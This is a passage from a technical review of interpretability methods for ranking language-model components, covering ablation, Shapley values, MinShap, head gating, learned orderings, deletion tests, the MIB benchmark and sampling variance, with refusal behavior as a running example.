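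The type of corruption also affects the ranking. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the embeddings with swapping key words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring groups of five MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. On GPT-2 small's name-completion task, different heads ranked as important under the two corruptions. One head known to help with the task appeared to hurt performance under noise, apparently because the noise had destroyed its normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, though they don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

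Li and Janson replaced the noise in the GPT-2 XL experiment with an optimal constant for the subject's embeddings. At the last token, the best group of five attention layers then restored 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. Groups centered on layers 15 to 23 restored an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. Noise had evidently understated the effect of the important layers and overstated that of the unimportant ones.

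### The cost of one pass per component

Ablation takes one forward pass per component and prompt, which requires little compute for the heads of a small model. Huang's analysis of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, including the controls, took 199 seconds on a laptop processor, partly because the random sets reuse scores Huang had already computed for single heads.

Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task. With that many prompts, ablating every neuron in Qwen3-4B one at a time would take about 350 million forward passes, compared with 1.2 million for its heads and MLP blocks. They therefore used attribution to build their lists and ablation only to check them.

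The more careful methods take even more compute. Resampling needs several draws per component to average out chance, and optimal ablation needs a separate gradient descent run for each component. Kousar and Zia settled on ten shuffled controls per component, which multiplies the number of passes by eleven. The extra controls were justified because, in their largest model, three blocks seemed to matter more than their controls with a single shuffle, but none of the three did with ten.

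## What do Shapley values and searches over groups of components add?

Ablating one component at a time leaves the rest of the network fully active, so it misses redundant components. Restoring one at a time leaves the rest fully replaced, so it misses components that affect the behavior only in combination. A Shapley value averages a component's effect over these two states and all the mixtures in between. Search methods use the same mixtures to look for a set or an ordering of components that preserves the behavior.

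### The value function comes first

For $n$ components, the Shapley value of component $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r}\left[v(S_j(r)\cup\{j\}) - v(S_j(r))\right]$$

This is the LMG formula, except that $r$ is now an order for switching on components and a value function $v$ replaces $R^2$. Here $v(S)$ is the behavior metric when the components in $S$ compute normally and all the others output their replacement values. The formula does not specify $v$, so the researcher has to choose a metric, prompts and replacement values before computing the average.

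Whether two heads have independent or synergistic effects can depend on the metric. Suppose the logit gap starts at −1.5, two heads each add 1, and the model refuses when the gap is above zero. If the metric is the gap, the heads' effects add, and each head has a Shapley value of 1. If the metric is the refusal rate, neither head alone changes it, but both together raise it from 0 to 1, so each head has a Shapley value of 0.5.

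The replacement value matters just as much. The effects of heads J and K in the earlier example add, so the order makes no difference and their Shapley values equal their ablation scores. Replacing outputs with those from a matched harmless prompt instead of zeros therefore cuts J's Shapley value from 5 to 0. Averaging over orders doesn't correct a misleading replacement value. It may make the problem worse, because about half of the states along each order have most of the components replaced, and Oskin's results suggest the replacement value matters most in those states.

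Shapley values for components can be negative because switching on a component can lower the behavior metric, whereas adding a predictor to a regression never lowers $R^2$. Statisticians' doubts about the Shapley axioms also apply to components, since nobody would run a model in most of the states being averaged.

### From brain lesions to Neuron Shapley

The method came to neural networks from neuroscience. Studies that disable one brain region at a time miss regions that back each other up. In 2004, Alon Keinan and colleagues proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which disables many combinations of regions and computes each region's Shapley value from the results. It worked for both artificial and biological networks.

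In 2020, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied Shapley values to large image classifiers with a method called Neuron Shapley. They found that removing the 30 top-ranked filters (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, which has thousands of filters. In 2023, William Held and Diyi Yang computed Shapley values for the attention heads of multilingual models to find heads that interfere with a particular language. Removing those heads improved performance in that language.

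### Estimating the average

Ten components have 1,024 subsets, but 1,000 heads have about $10^{301}$, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of random orderings of the components. For each ordering, they start with every component replaced, switch the components on one at a time, and record how much the metric changes at each step. This gives one measurement per component, and averaging a component's measurements over many orderings gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

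The error shrinks slowly as more orders are sampled. For head A in the redundancy example, which contributes 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, the standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.016 after 1,000. These errors are small enough to distinguish A from a head with a value of 0.3, but too large to rank hundreds of heads whose true values differ by a thousandth.

For 1,000 heads, each order takes about 1,000 evaluations of the metric, so 1,000 orders take a million. With 100 prompts per evaluation, that is 100 million forward passes, compared with 100,000 for ablating each head once.

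Truncation is one of two shortcuts in Neuron Shapley. For each order of the components, the method starts from the intact network, removes components in reverse order, and stops once performance has fallen to about chance. The remaining components get a contribution of zero for that order. This saves a lot of computation and loses little accuracy, unless some component could restore the behavior from that state.

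The second shortcut borrows from bandit algorithms, which decide how to divide a limited number of trials among options. To find the top 20 heads, the researcher keeps a confidence interval for each head and stops sampling those that are clearly inside or outside the top 20. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 heads are still in doubt after 100 orders, which take 100,000 evaluations. Measuring each of these 50 another 900 times, at two evaluations per measurement, adds 90,000, for a total of 190,000 instead of a million. The estimates for heads dropped early stay rough, so the full ranking is less reliable than the top 20.

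### Shapley values for the experts of a language model

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied multi-perturbation analysis to Mixtral 8x7B. Each of this model's 32 layers has eight alternative MLP blocks, known as experts, and a router that sends each token to two of them. The value function was performance on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities when the experts outside the subset were left out of the computation. Sampling 1,000 orders of the 256 experts took just under nine days on one A100 GPU, or about three seconds per subset. At that speed, the same number of orders for 1,000 heads would take about five weeks.

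Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to remove experts on a separate set of school mathematics problems, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced accuracy to zero.

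The scores clearly separate experts that matter from those that don't. But these tests compare the top of the list with the bottom, without comparing the list to one from single ablations, so they don't show that the nine days of computation produced a better ranking.

The same study tested weight magnitude on small networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks of up to about 50 hidden neurons, trained without a penalty on large weights, the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. The correlation was high when training penalized the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Magnitude may therefore be a reasonable guide to importance only in networks trained in a way that removes unneeded weights.

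### All 1,024 subsets of ten heads

Sampling is unnecessary when the set is small. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten heads from GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit and ran the model with every subset of them, mean-ablating the heads left out. This took about 21 minutes on one processor. For each head, they recorded how much adding it improved the logit difference between the two names in each of the 512 combinations of the other nine.

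| Head | Role | Lowest gain | Gain with the other nine ablated | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repetition | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 |
| 9.9 | Copies a name to the output | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | Copies a name to the output | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 |
| 9.6 | Copies a name to the output | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 |

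A Shapley value would average the gains in each row into one number between the lowest and the highest. For head 8.6, those gains differ by a factor of more than five. Restoring head 10.0 alone does harm, but restoring it with the right other heads helps substantially, probably because a head that copies names needs other heads to steer it away from the wrong name.

Aghilar and colleagues measure a head's redundancy as its gain when restored alone minus its lowest gain, and its synergy as its highest gain minus its gain when restored alone. They conclude that single-component patching misses heads such as 10.0 and 9.9. However, they compare against restoring one head, and ablating one head from the intact circuit might have revealed these heads. Because their measures use the lowest and highest gains, a single unusual combination out of 512 can also determine a head's score.

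They scored pairs of heads in a similar way, by how far the joint gain exceeds (synergy) or falls short of (redundancy) the sum of the separate gains. The induction head 5.5 and the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name were strongly synergistic, with an average synergy of 0.383 and redundancy of 0.003. Head 5.5 and a head that detects duplicate tokens were purely redundant, with a synergy of 0 and redundancy of 0.226. Even pairs of heads with the same role, which might be expected to be substitutes, had more synergy than redundancy: 0.272 and 0.165 for name-copying heads, and 0.200 and 0.039 for steering heads.

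These results depend on which heads the analysis includes. When Aghilar and colleagues extended it to 26 heads, redundancy slightly exceeded synergy within both roles. The gain from restoring only head 8.6 fell from 0.467 to 0.017, because 25 other heads were now ablated instead of nine. A head's Shapley value likewise depends on which other components are players in the game and which stay on throughout.

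### A Shapley score without a behavior

A Shapley score may have nothing to do with the model's behavior if the value function doesn't measure it. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines the value of a set of heads as the joint entropy of their attention, which measures how unpredictable the heads' most-attended tokens are across 500 mathematics problems. The calculation doesn't use the model's output, so a head with highly variable attention would score well even if later layers used nothing it wrote.

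The importance score keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs:

$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} I(i;j)$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of head $i$'s attention and $I(i;j)$ is the mutual information between two heads, meaning how much one head's attention reveals about the other's. The plus sign appears to be a mistake. By the general formula in the same paper, the pair term is $H_{ij} - H_i - H_j$, which is *minus* the mutual information. Suppose two heads attend identically and each has an entropy of $h$. Their joint entropy is also $h$, so their Shapley values should be $h/2$ each. The printed formula gives each head $1.5h$, so it rewards heads for duplicating others.

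The entropy estimates are also limited by the sample size. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer has a mutual information of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest value that 500 samples can give. Any two heads would reach it if each head's recorded attention pattern were different on every problem, even if the heads were unrelated. The value therefore doesn't establish that the heads are uniformly redundant, which is how Bouchaffra explains it.

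Pruning the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while random pruning raised it to about 38.0. At pruning rates up to about 12%, random pruning sometimes did better. Attention entropy may be loosely related to how useful a head is in GPT-2, but these results give no reason to expect that the score can be used to find the heads behind a particular behavior.

### What a single number hides

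Even with a sensible value function, equal Shapley values can conceal redundancy, synergy or neither, as the earlier examples with two heads showed. A pairwise interaction term separates the three cases:

$$I_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)$$

This is the interaction score of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, applied to two components instead of to one component and the rest of the model. A negative score again means redundancy, and a positive score means synergy. The drawback is the number of pairs to score, which is 499,500 for 1,000 heads.

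Pair terms can also miss or misrepresent interactions among three components. Aghilar and colleagues consider an output that is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. If the third input is random, you can't predict the output any better by knowing the other two, so the inputs interact only as a set of three. They prove that some standard pair indices give every pair a score of zero, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of ±1/4 that look like ordinary pairwise interaction. They present this as a failure on one minimal example and don't claim that pair scores always mislead. Scoring triples as well would require 166 million more scores for 1,000 heads.

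Scoring groups needs fewer evaluations if the researcher already suspects which components belong together. When the redundant heads A and B count as one player, that player adds 1 in every order and gets a Shapley value of 1, compared with 0.3 for head C. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, can suggest which heads to group. The researcher can also build up the group greedily, as Zhou and colleagues did with safety heads.

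### MinShap and its assumption

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the average in the Shapley formula with the minimum:

$$\phi_j^{\min} = \min_{S \not\ni j}\,\left[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

They illustrate it with a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the outcome directly. Each step adds independent noise with variance 1. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ get credit although neither improves a prediction that already uses $X_3$. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1.

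MinShap assumes null monotonicity, which means that if a component adds nothing to some set, it adds nothing to any larger set containing that one. Zheng and Raskutti prove that, under this assumption and when contributions can't be negative, a component's minimum contribution is zero exactly when its leave-one-out importance is zero. With perfect knowledge of $v$, MinShap therefore selects the same components as LOCO. MinShap's selections are more stable when data are limited. In one of their simulations, the sets MinShap selected from different samples had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for LOCO.

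Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying MinShap to attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, while warning that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or changes in the network's behavior under ablation could break the assumption. Synergy does break it, because head D of the synergistic pair contributes 0 when added before E and 1 when added after it. Its minimum is therefore zero, and MinShap would discard a head that the behavior requires. For redundant heads the assumption can hold, but MinShap then gives both A and B a score of zero, as single ablation does. MinShap tests whether a component is dispensable, which is useful for pruning one component but gives little information about the effect of removing several.

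The "lowest gain" in the ten-head study is the minimum that MinShap uses. It was negative for four of the ten heads, including all three that copy names, so contributions in a real network can be negative. Ranking by the minimum would put those three heads last, even though they write the answer to the output.

### Fitting a gate to every head

A researcher can also search for a set of components directly, without scoring them first. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits all the gates at once by gradient descent, so that the model predicts the correct text as well as possible. The method needs no contrasting prompts, and fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

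An open gate doesn't show that a head helps, because a head that does nothing can also keep its gate at 1 without affecting the result. After an initial fit, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with a small pressure towards 1 and once with a small pressure towards 0. The gate of a facilitating head stays near 1 in both fits because closing it would hurt performance, while that of an interfering head stays near 0 in both. An irrelevant head's gate moves towards 1 in the first of these fits and towards 0 in the second.

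The method has trouble with redundant heads. When the gates are pushed towards 0, either A's or B's can close without hurting performance, as long as the other stays open. Which head counts as facilitating can therefore depend on chance. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each of four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task. For syntax questions in the 1-billion-parameter model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.2% were in all ten. The results for mathematics were more consistent, at 81.1% and 38.3%.

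Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Noise in the fitting could also contribute. Either way, a list from one run shows one sufficient set, and if those heads were ablated, other heads might perform the task instead. Closing a gate also zero-ablates the head, so a head that writes a large constant vector can look essential.

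A contrastive version searches for heads needed for one task but not another by fitting a single set of gates to preserve performance on one version of a task while destroying it on another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate following written instructions from inferring a task from examples. For forming plurals, one set of gates lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions but only from 98% to 92% with examples. Removing the ability to use examples was less selective, since it also cut accuracy with instructions to 21%.

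### Learning an ordering

A set of gates is fitted for one balance between size and performance, so a researcher who wants sets of several sizes has to repeat the fit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a single ordering for all sizes. The method uses pairs of prompts, a base prompt that produces the behavior and a source prompt that supplies the replacement values. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step goes as follows:

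1. Draw a random budget $k$ between 1 and $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of components, and a pair of prompts.
2. Turn the scores into a soft mask, $\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the constant $c_k$ makes the mask values sum to $k$.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, giving each component an output of $\alpha_j$ times what it computes plus $(1-\alpha_j)$ times its value on the source prompt.
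4. Measure how well the behavior survives, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.

With four components scored 2, 1, 0 and −1 and a budget of 2, the constant is −0.5 and the mask values are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. With a budget of 1, the constant is about −1.9 and the mask values are 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05. Changing the budget moves every mask value in the same direction without changing their order, so the top $k$ components are always among the top $k+1$.

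The best sets of different sizes needn't be nested. In a model where D and E together contribute 1 and C contributes 0.3, the best single head is C and the best pair is D and E. No ordering gives both, so the learned ordering can't be optimal at every size. This may matter little in practice, since older methods that learn a separate mask for each size produced nearly nested sets on the tasks Arora and colleagues tested.

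The objective also treats redundancy differently from the Shapley value. In the example with A, B and C, the ordering that preserves the most signal across budgets is A, C, B (or B, C, A). Heads A and B are equally capable, but once A is active, B adds nothing and C adds 0.3, so B ranks last. The Shapley value ranks both A and B above C. The learned ordering is better for finding a small set of components that produces the behavior. Someone designing a monitor would want to find every component that could produce it, and the Shapley value is better for that.

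### The link to integrated gradients

At each step, a component's score moves according to its gradient estimate of patching, minus a weighted average of the estimates for all components. Since every score starts at zero, the first mask is uniform: with a budget of $k$, each component has a mask value of $t = k/n$. Averaging over random budgets therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from fully replaced to fully active. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to

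$$\text{IG}_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{IG}_i$$

up to a small error, where $\text{IG}$ is integrated gradients with extra weight, $6t(1-t)$, on the middle of the path.

Later steps depart from integrated gradients because the mask is no longer uniform. The gradient for a component is then computed in a network where the higher-ranked components are mostly active and the lower-ranked ones are mostly replaced. The proof also doesn't cover every optimizer. Arora and colleagues mostly use Adam, whose updates can depend almost entirely on the sign of the gradient rather than its size. They had to adjust its settings to rank individual neurons.

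For whole heads and MLP blocks, training took 500 steps of one forward and one backward pass each. This is a tiny fraction of the computation that sampled Shapley values require, but it gives an ordering of components for one objective, not an estimate of each component's average contribution.

### An impossibility theorem and a reply

In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published a theorem about attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. As Arora and colleagues state it, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. A method is complete if its scores sum to the total change from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

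A function of one activation shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is 0 when the activation is 0, rises to 3 at 0.8, and falls to 2 at the actual value of 1. A complete method must give the activation a score of 2, which correctly predicts the effect of a full ablation that sets it to zero. But a small *increase* in the activation would lower the output, even though the score is positive. The theorem is therefore most relevant to someone who wants to strengthen or weaken a component slightly.

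Arora and colleagues reply that their method is neither complete nor linear. Adding 10 to every score leaves the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. And if there is only one component, its mask value must equal the budget whatever its score, so the score stays at zero. This shows that the theorem doesn't apply, but not that the method predicts local changes any better. Their stronger reply is that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend optimizing directly for the task at hand, which the method does. The ordering was trained to preserve a behavior with few components, so it is evidence about that task, and other uses need their own tests.

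### Where the rankings agree

The learned ordering leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, although integrated gradients came close or did better on a measure that rewards small sets. Arora and colleagues also used the method to rank the weight changes from instruction tuning and found that a small share of them accounts for much of a model's refusal behavior.

On the benchmark's tasks, several methods ranked whole heads and MLP blocks in an order similar to the learned ranking. These methods were patching one component at a time, a sampled form of integrated gradients, one version of relevance propagation and older mask-learning methods. Redundancy and synergy between components evidently didn't make the ranking from single patching very different from that of a search over sets on these tasks.

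The weaker gradient methods disagreed with the learned ranking mainly about MLP blocks, with no such clear disagreement about attention heads. This fits earlier evidence from GPT-2 Large, where ordinary gradients were almost uncorrelated with patching for MLP outputs. A low-compute gradient ranking may therefore be adequate for a study of attention heads alone. It is riskier for refusal, because Weng and colleagues found that late MLPs add most of the harm-specific push towards refusal tokens.

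## How can a ranking be tested?

Several methods could agree on a ranking and all be wrong, and nobody has a true ranking of a language model's components to check them against. The closest substitute is a model built to a known design. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to complete names using connections they had fixed in advance, then checked how often each method ranked a connection in use above one that wasn't. One version of integrated gradients did so with probability 0.81. Patching one connection at a time, which measures each effect exactly, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ordering. Exact patching sometimes did worse than its approximations elsewhere too. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they could run it on fewer prompts, and because a connection's effect on its own can be a poor guide to its effect alongside others.

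With an ordinary model, researchers can test a ranking only by checking its predictions. Deleting the lowest-ranked components should disrupt the behavior little, while deleting the highest-ranked ones should disrupt it a lot. Repeating the ranking on a new sample of prompts should also give a similar result.

### Deleting from both ends

*Deletion tests* remove components in ranked order and measure the effect on the network. An early version, in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), altered the pixels of an image. The classifier's score fell faster when the highest-ranked pixels were altered first than when the order was random or reversed.

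Eswar and colleagues apply the idea to neuron rows. For each percentage $k$ they zero the lowest-ranked rows and measure perplexity, then start again with the intact model and zero the highest-ranked rows. The difference is what they call the validity gap:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{PPL}_{\text{highest first}}(k) - \text{PPL}_{\text{lowest first}}(k)$$

These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, with the ratio of the two perplexities added.

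| Ranking | Lowest 30% zeroed | Highest 30% zeroed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 6.7 |
| Wanda, summed by row | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 2.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 14,300 |
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 10,000 |
| The two attribution methods combined | 66 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 23,300 |

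The gap is a poor summary because average activation gets more than half the gap of integrated gradients, even though zeroing the rows it ranked lowest wrecked the model. The ratio is a more natural comparison, since perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. It separates the attribution methods from the others by a factor of more than a thousand, and it moves LRP from first place to third. LRP was best at finding rows the model needs, but the rows it ranked lowest were less safe to delete than the rows integrated gradients ranked lowest. Only the lowest-first result matters for pruning.

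### Matched random controls

Like single ablations, deletion tests need random controls, ideally with the same number, layers and type of components as the ranked list.

The number of components removed is the easiest property to match, but mismatches still occur. The audit's best lowest-first result, a perplexity of 10.7, came from zeroing only the rows that both attribution methods ranked in the bottom 30%. That set is smaller than either method's own bottom 30%, so part of the improvement may come from zeroing fewer rows.

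To control for layer, Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows, taking the same number from each layer as each method had chosen. With the counts from integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301 for the random rows and 98 for the method's own rows. With LRP's counts, it was 459 for the random rows and 830 for LRP's own. They compare both controls with the combined ranking's perplexity of 66, which hides this difference between the two methods. Apparently, the rows at the bottom of LRP's ranking were in suitable layers, but the choice of rows within those layers was worse than chance.

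Component type matters when a list mixes attention heads with MLP blocks. Most models have many more heads than blocks, so a random control would consist mostly of heads. Because each block contains thousands of neurons, a list full of MLP blocks would probably beat that control on any task.

Deletion also puts the network into states that never occurred in training. Eswar and colleagues reply that they zero equally many rows from each end of the ranking, so any general disruption cancels in the difference, and that random rankings gave a gap near zero or below it. This shows that deletion alone doesn't create a gap, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the size of the rows' outputs, which none of these controls match. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes another remedy for inputs, which is to retrain the model after each deletion. For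 components, retraining would hide redundancy, as refitting a regression does.

### When the test resembles the method

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes deletion tests for assuming that inputs act separately. Network components often interact, and when they do, which ranking scores best depends on the test. In the earlier three-head example, heads A and B can each supply a signal of 1.0, and C adds 0.3. The table gives the signal that remains.

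| Ranking | Delete top 1 | Delete top 2 | Keep only top 1 | Keep only top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation: C, A, B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Shapley value: A, B, C | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Learned ordering: A, C, B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A good ranking leaves little signal in the deletion columns and a lot in the other two. Single ablation necessarily does best when the test deletes one head, because that test repeats the measurement that produced the ranking. The Shapley ranking does best when the test deletes two heads. The learned ordering is designed to preserve the signal with few heads, and no other ranking does better at that.

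A method also scores better when it uses the same replacement value as the test. Mueller and colleagues test rankings with counterfactual values, using an error measure where 0 is best and random orderings get about 0.75. For name completion in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had an error of 0.03 when it also used counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. The difference was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the error was 0.01 with counterfactual values and 0.04 with means. Good results are more convincing when the test uses a different replacement value or kind of intervention from the method.

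### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks: name completion, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors named in the prompt, and school science questions. None of the tasks tests refusal. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner, and the final scoring uses a private test set.

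The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share $k$ of the model active and gives everything else its value on the counterfactual prompt. If $m(k)$ is the resulting logit difference between the two prompts' correct answers, faithfulness is

$$f(k) = \frac{m(k) - m(0)}{m(1) - m(0)}$$

This is 0 if the top share recovers none of the behavior and 1 if it matches the full model. MIB measures $f$ at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% and computes two areas:

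$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR is high when the ranking starts with components that help the model perform the task. CMD, the error measure above, is 0 only when every set gives the "same strength of preference for the correct answer as the full model" (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

On average, a version of integrated gradients that scores connections did best on both. Rankings of whole heads and blocks did poorly, partly because keeping a head counts as keeping every connection that leaves it.

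Arora and colleagues, whose learned ordering leads the benchmark, point out two flaws in CPR. First, it has no upper limit, because leaving out components that oppose the correct answer can push faithfulness above 1. A ranking that matched the model at every size would score 1, but the leading entry averages 5.6. Second, overshooting at one size can offset failure at another. CMD avoids this by counting overshoot as error.

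The other flaw is that large sets dominate the area. Six of the ten sizes are at or below 5%, but they cover only 5% of the axis. Suppose one ranking recovers the whole behavior with 1% of the model, another needs 10%, and neither recovers anything at smaller sizes. Their CPRs are 0.99 and 0.925, a small difference given that the second set is ten times larger. A random ordering recovers almost nothing up to 50% of the model but everything at 100%, and the line between those two points adds a triangle of area 0.25 to its CPR. Large sets dominate CMD in the same way.

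Arora and colleagues propose an alternative called compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the reduced model still prefers the correct answer, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale. The score can't exceed 1, and the two rankings in the example would get 0.72 and 0.38. Its drawback is that it doesn't measure effects too small to change the preferred answer.

Dividing by the full model's behavior can also produce extreme values on single prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe a prompt on which faithfulness was 0.27 away from its ideal value of 1 with 31 connections and about 80 away with a larger set. They trace such extremes mostly to prompts on which the full model barely responds to the change of input. If the metric changes by 0.01 in the full model and by 0.21 in the reduced one, faithfulness is 21, although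 the two changes differ by only 0.2. Averaging the changes over prompts before dividing makes such extremes less likely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported in 2024 that small, reasonable variations in how researchers measure faithfulness often change the result significantly.

### Recurring components and specific ones

A ranking can pass a deletion test because its top components matter for everything the model does. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, questions about colors in the prompt, and easy and hard science questions. They scored units on 1,000 prompts per task with RelP and with EAP-IG, a method based on integrated gradients, and took the top 10% for each prompt. A task's circuit consisted of the units in the top 10% for at least half of its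 prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

| Measure (EAP-IG / RelP) | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Damage beyond that of a random set, as a share of accuracy | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| Extra damage from a task's own circuit compared with other tasks' circuits, in points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |
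| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for one task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Component-level circuits, made of attention heads and MLP blocks, recur across prompts but aren't specific to their task. Neuron-level circuits are specific but include few of the neurons that matter for any one prompt. Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features only in Gemma 2 2B, where the features behaved much like neurons. The neurons for name completion were an exception, since zeroing them left accuracy on that task unchanged. The heads and blocks that belonged only to the addition circuit were also an exception. They were fairly specific, since zeroing them removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

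The two methods agreed weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.36 for heads and blocks. Switching methods changed the circuit more than switching tasks did, because the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks, which overlapped by 0.56.

Part of this comes from ranking heads and MLP blocks together. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two lists of 24 blocks must overlap by at least 0.85, whatever the tasks. The small number of blocks also weakens the random controls, which Li and Subramani match to the circuit by number and type of component. Only two MLP blocks lie outside the circuit, so the match can't be exact. Removing a control that is smaller or contains more heads would probably do less damage, which would make the circuit look more necessary than it is. The finding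 about specificity doesn't depend on random sets, so this problem doesn't affect it. Ranking heads and blocks separately would better test whether the components are really shared.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. Li and Subramani suggest that models may generalize by sharing components in this way, reusing the same operations for many purposes. If so, a refusal ranking could correctly place general-purpose components at the top and still be useless for a targeted edit.

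### How much of a ranking is sampling error?

A component's score is usually an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are sampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the scores of connections in GPT-2 small vary from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the mean for exact patching, and often exceeded the mean for attribution patching.

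Suppose two heads have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, with standard deviations half as large. If their scores vary independently, the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 760 prompts. If the standard deviations equal the means, it takes about 3,000 prompts. The scores of the many heads with almost no effect can be even closer together.

Méloux and colleagues also rebuilt circuits for three simple tasks in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. Circuits from prompts resampled with replacement had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. The overlap was 0.79 across new datasets and 0.80 across paraphrases, though the paraphrase test left out one of the tasks. The method's settings could matter even more. On a task about choosing a later year, six of seven configurations produced circuits that disagreed with the full Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model on 19–20%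 of prompts, but those circuits' overlap with the median circuit was as low as 0.09. The circuits contained only 10 to 28 connections, so replacing a few changes the overlap substantially. Still, their similar error rates give no reason to prefer one circuit over another.

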